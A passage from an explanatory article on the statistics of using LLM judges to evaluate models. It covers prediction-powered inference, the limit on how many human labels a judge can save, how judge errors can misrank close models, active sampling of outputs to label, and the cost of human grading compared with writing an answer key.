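| Other 9,700 answers | 78% | Not graded |

The judge overestimated the share of good answers in the sample by 8 points, so the PPI estimate is 78 − 8 = 70%. The human labels alone would have given 72%. The judge accepted slightly more of the sample than of the pool, which suggests that the sample had a slightly higher share of good answers, and PPI adjusts for that.

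The correction works for a judge with any bias, as long as the sample is random. But it assumes the human labels are correct, so any mistakes in them carry over into the result. In the DeepFact study, experts missed more than a quarter of the planted errors.

The precision of the estimate depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about single answers. Suppose the judge accepted 36 answers in the sample that people rejected, and rejected 12 that people accepted. The 95% margin of error is then about 4.5 points, compared with 5.1 for the human labels alone. A weight λ on the judge's scores can improve this:

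estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the pool − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the first formula, and λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight here is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of 70.7% with a margin of 4.2 points. With the best weight, a bad judge can't make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate the weight from the same small sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each system being compared. Arawjo also warns against using the labeled answers to adjust the judge's prompt, because the judge will then look more accurate on those answers than it is on the rest.

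### How much is a label worth?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much a judge can add when every verdict is right or wrong. They describe the situation with three numbers:

- b is the model's true score, the share of its answers that are right.
- p is the judge's true-positive rate, the share of right answers that it accepts.
- q is the judge's true-negative rate, the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

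These determine r, the correlation between the human scores and the judge's scores. With an unlimited supply of judged answers, n human labels do the work of

n / (1 − r²)

labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can get more out of the same scores.

Suppose b = 0.8, p = 0.9 and q = 0.6. Out of 1,000 answers, the counts are:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
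|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 840 of the 1,000 answers (84%). It wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects, so it also reports the correct score of 80%. Yet the squared correlation (r²) between its verdicts and the truth is only 0.25, so combining the judge with 300 human labels gives an estimate only as precise as 300/(1 − 0.25) = 400 human labels would give alone.

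The 84% is only four points above the 80% that a judge would reach by accepting every answer, which would save no labels. When the judge in the example rejects an answer, that answer still has a 40% chance of being right.

The judge's lack of net bias doesn't help either, because the evaluators don't know about it and have to estimate the bias from a sample in which the judge is sometimes too generous and sometimes too strict. The judge saves human labels only because its scores are given a weight of λ = 0.5. With λ = 1, it would save none, since its disagreements with people vary as much from answer to answer as the human scores do.

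The pool also has to be much larger than the sample. Arawjo gives a version of the formula for a pool of N judged answers, including the n that people label:

effective labels = n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

With 300 human labels in a pool of 1,000, the judge in the example raises the effective number of labels to only 364. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when r² is at least 0.4 but not when it is below 0.2.

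### Why the limit is a factor of two

Dorner and colleagues' main result applies when a model is at least as good at its task as the judge is at grading it, as often happens with a new model that outperforms every available judge. If the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the model's score b, using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

The reason is that a judge that makes many mistakes leaves too much uncertainty about each answer:

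1. Without a judge, the human scores have a variance of b(1 − b). This is the uncertainty that the labels have to average out.
2. The judge's verdict changes the probability that an answer is right to some value t. The variance that remains is the average of t(1 − t). In the example, t is 0.9 for accepted answers and 0.4 for rejected ones, so the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.12.
3. If someone guessed "right" with probability t and "wrong" otherwise, the guess would be mistaken with probability 2t(1 − t). The remaining variance is therefore half this guesser's error rate.
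4. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge's agreement is no higher than b, the guesser's error rate is at least 1 − b, the model's own error rate. The remaining variance is then at least (1 − b)/2.

Dividing (1 − b)/2 by the original variance b(1 − b) gives 1/(2b), so at least half of the variance remains and the labels can at most double in value. More precisely, their value can increase by a factor of at most 2b. For a model that scores 80%, the factor can't exceed 1.6.

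This limit doesn't apply to the judge in the example, because its agreement of 84% is higher than the model's 80%, but its factor is still only 1.33.

### How judge errors reorder close models

Human labels are still useful when evaluators only want to know which model is better, because a judge, like an incomplete key, can misrank two models if its error rates differ between them. Suppose a second model scores 83% and gives more unusual answers, so the judge accepts only 87% of its right answers instead of 90%. The judge's score for it is then 0.83 × 0.87 + 0.17 × 0.4, or 79%, which ranks it below the model that scores 80%.

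The order can even reverse. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks a model right when their answers agree. Two better models get the same 80 questions right, plus 5 and 15 of the others. The judge marks them wrong only on those extra 5 and 15 questions, so it scores them 95 and 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95.

Dorner and colleagues saw a milder version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of the questions correctly, but using its answers as the key produced a very inaccurate ranking of the ten leading models of July 2024. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random, ranked them almost correctly because its errors didn't depend on which model it was judging.

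High agreement can also give evaluators false confidence. In Arawjo's simulations of binary verdicts, tests on uncorrected judge scores could find a difference between two equally good systems 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, even with a kappa of 0.81. For ratings on a scale, the risk was highest when agreement was at the level usually called "almost perfect". Arawjo therefore advises correcting the judge's scores however high the agreement is.

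### What the experiments found

Dorner and colleagues calculated r² from complete sets of true and judged scores to see how much judges could reduce the number of human labels needed on real benchmarks. On MMLU, the judges were GPT-4, a Claude Sonnet model and Llama 3 70B, and each judge's own answers replaced the key. The reduction factor stayed below two, and often well below, except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

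On MT-Bench, GPT-4's choices between pairs of answers were compared with the majority choice of experts. The factor came close to two for some of the six models but never exceeded it. On TruthfulQA, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

A judge can convey more by giving a probability instead of a yes or no. When Llama 3.1 405B did this on MMLU, the factor rose for every model. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which is about five points less accurate than the judge, but did not exceed two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

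The limit depends on how the judge compares with the model being tested. Current judges are much better than these models, which date from 2024 or earlier, but the models that people want to test have improved too. MMLU is also an unfavorable case, because the judge has to work out the answer itself, and seeing the model's answer doesn't help.

Human preferences can be even harder to predict than right answers. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, used as a judge, agreed with 68% of human choices in about 55,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. If people and the judge each chose the first answer half the time, r² would be about 0.13, and 100 human labels combined with the judge's choices would give an estimate as precise as 116 human labels alone. The paper's method uses the judge only on comparisons where a classifier predicts that the judge will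 agree with people, so its gains depend on how accurate the classifier is.

### When can a judge save more?

The limit of two doesn't apply if the judge is clearly better at grading than the model is at answering. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit becomes 2/ε. For example, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four.

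This can happen when checking is easier than answering, for example when the answer is a program the judge can run, or when developers test a small, cheap model with a much stronger judge. A sound reference also makes grading easier, but someone has to pay for it.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human labels a good judge could save. If a study would need 200 human labels without a judge and r² is 0.7, it needs only 65 with 2,000 judged outputs. Judging more outputs can't reduce that number below 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60. If r² is 0.25, the minimum is 150. To plan this way, evaluators have to know r² in advance, usually from a pilot study, and a pilot on older models may overstate how well the judge will do on a new one.

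A judge that looks inaccurate on single systems can still help compare them. If it scores both systems two points too high on a sentence, the errors cancel when the scores are subtracted. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) applied PPI to the difference between two translation systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* With a large pool, the share of labels saved equals the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences.

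They tested this on six datasets in which people had scored every translation, so the true differences between systems were known. Intervals based only on an LLM judge's scores were supposed to contain the true difference 95% of the time but did so only about 30% of the time. Intervals from PPI came close to 95% and were narrower than those from human labels alone. Having people grade the two systems on different sentences, rather than the same ones, raised the variance of the PPI estimates by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

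### Choosing which outputs to label

People can also focus on labeling the answers that the judge is most likely to score wrongly. This makes the sample unrepresentative, so each correction, the human score minus the judge score, needs a weight. If an answer had a one-in-five chance of selection, its correction counts five times. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every answer has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

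*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best selection probabilities for a given budget. In a test on Chatbot Arena, a collection of chatbot comparisons, its method reached the same precision with about 40% of the usual budget, which appears to beat the factor of two. The test used no human graders. Gemini 1.5 Flash served as the expensive expert, and the cheap judge was a small model trained to predict Gemini's choices.

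Most of that saving was also possible without selecting answers by the judge's uncertainty. Choosing answers at random, at the best fixed rate, did nearly as well on the full Chatbot Arena data and on a question-answering dataset with human labels. Selection helped more when the researchers kept only the comparisons on which the judge was most or least certain. It works only if the uncertainty estimates identify the judge's doubtful verdicts, and the researchers found theirs far from perfect.

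A simpler method divides the outputs into groups and labels more outputs in the groups where the judge is weaker. Kim's example has 1,000 outputs in two equal groups, with r² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. Matching 200 ordinary labels takes 94 with this method, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. By the same formula, sampling both groups at the same rate takes about 101. The largest saving in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%, and the saving was barely 2% when the groups differed less.

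In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) form the groups without a judge. A cheaper model answers each question ten times, and questions with more varied answers get a larger share of the labels. This saved 15% to 28% of the labels on four benchmarks. However, all four have answers that a program can extract and compare with a key, so it is unclear how much the method would save on advice or reports.

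### Can old labels correct the judge on a new model?

PPI needs a sample of labels for each model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an older correction from medical testing that could avoid this. They use labeled answers to estimate the judge's p and q, then calculate

true score = (share the judge accepts + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

For the judge that accepts 80% of answers, this gives (0.8 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.8, which is correct. The method remains valid even if the labeled set contains far more wrong answers than the test set, a case in which PPI could be biased. But it can be less precise than PPI, and it assumes that p and q are the same in both sets.

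That assumption is risky for a new model. In the earlier example, p fell from 0.90 to 0.87 for the model whose true score was 83%. Correcting its judged score of 79% with the old rates gives 78%, which is further from 83% than the uncorrected score. A few fresh labels could reveal a large change in the rates, but detecting a shift of three points would take many.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts PPI to platforms that compare many models and use earlier votes to choose which to compare next. A judge lets these platforms use cheaper comparisons more often, which lowered costs by up to 53% in simulations. Part of that saving comes from running cheaper models, so 53% isn't the share of votes the judge replaced. Sargent and colleagues also prove that some random human comparisons are still needed when the judge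 is imperfect.

Many more votes are needed. In an October 2026 snapshot of the mathematics leaderboard on Arena, the platform where people vote on chatbot answers, the statistical uncertainty was so large that the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th.

### Should people grade outputs or write references?

A person can grade an output without a complete answer key, but the label applies only to that output, so a new model's outputs need new labels.

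The invented budget for 200 expert questions shows how this affects the cost. Apart from writing the questions, which both methods require, the key cost $72,000. Suppose instead that experts at $100 an hour grade each model's answers, at 15 minutes per answer:

| Method | Labels per model | Cost per model | Costs more than the key from |
|---|---|---|---|
| People grade all 200 answers | 200 | $5,000 | 15th model |
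| PPI with the judge in the example (factor 1.33) | 150 | $3,750 | 20th model |
| PPI at the limit (factor 2) | 100 | $2,500 | 29th model |

The two PPI rows assume that the judge can also grade answers to thousands of similar questions, such as real user requests, and that people label a random sample of those answers. If an expert needed an hour per answer, grading all 200 answers for each model would cost more in total than the answer key once four models had been graded.

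An answer key is therefore cheaper for a public benchmark that will test dozens of models on questions with one short answer. Human labels make more sense when a company is choosing between three systems, or when the answers are reports or plans that no key can cover well.

Human grading is also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions that human experts grade, notes that adding newer models becomes harder as the organizers lose access to those experts. A second group of experts would give different scores, so a new model might look better only because its graders were more lenient. The organizers would need the new group to regrade some old outputs, which adds to the cost of every update.
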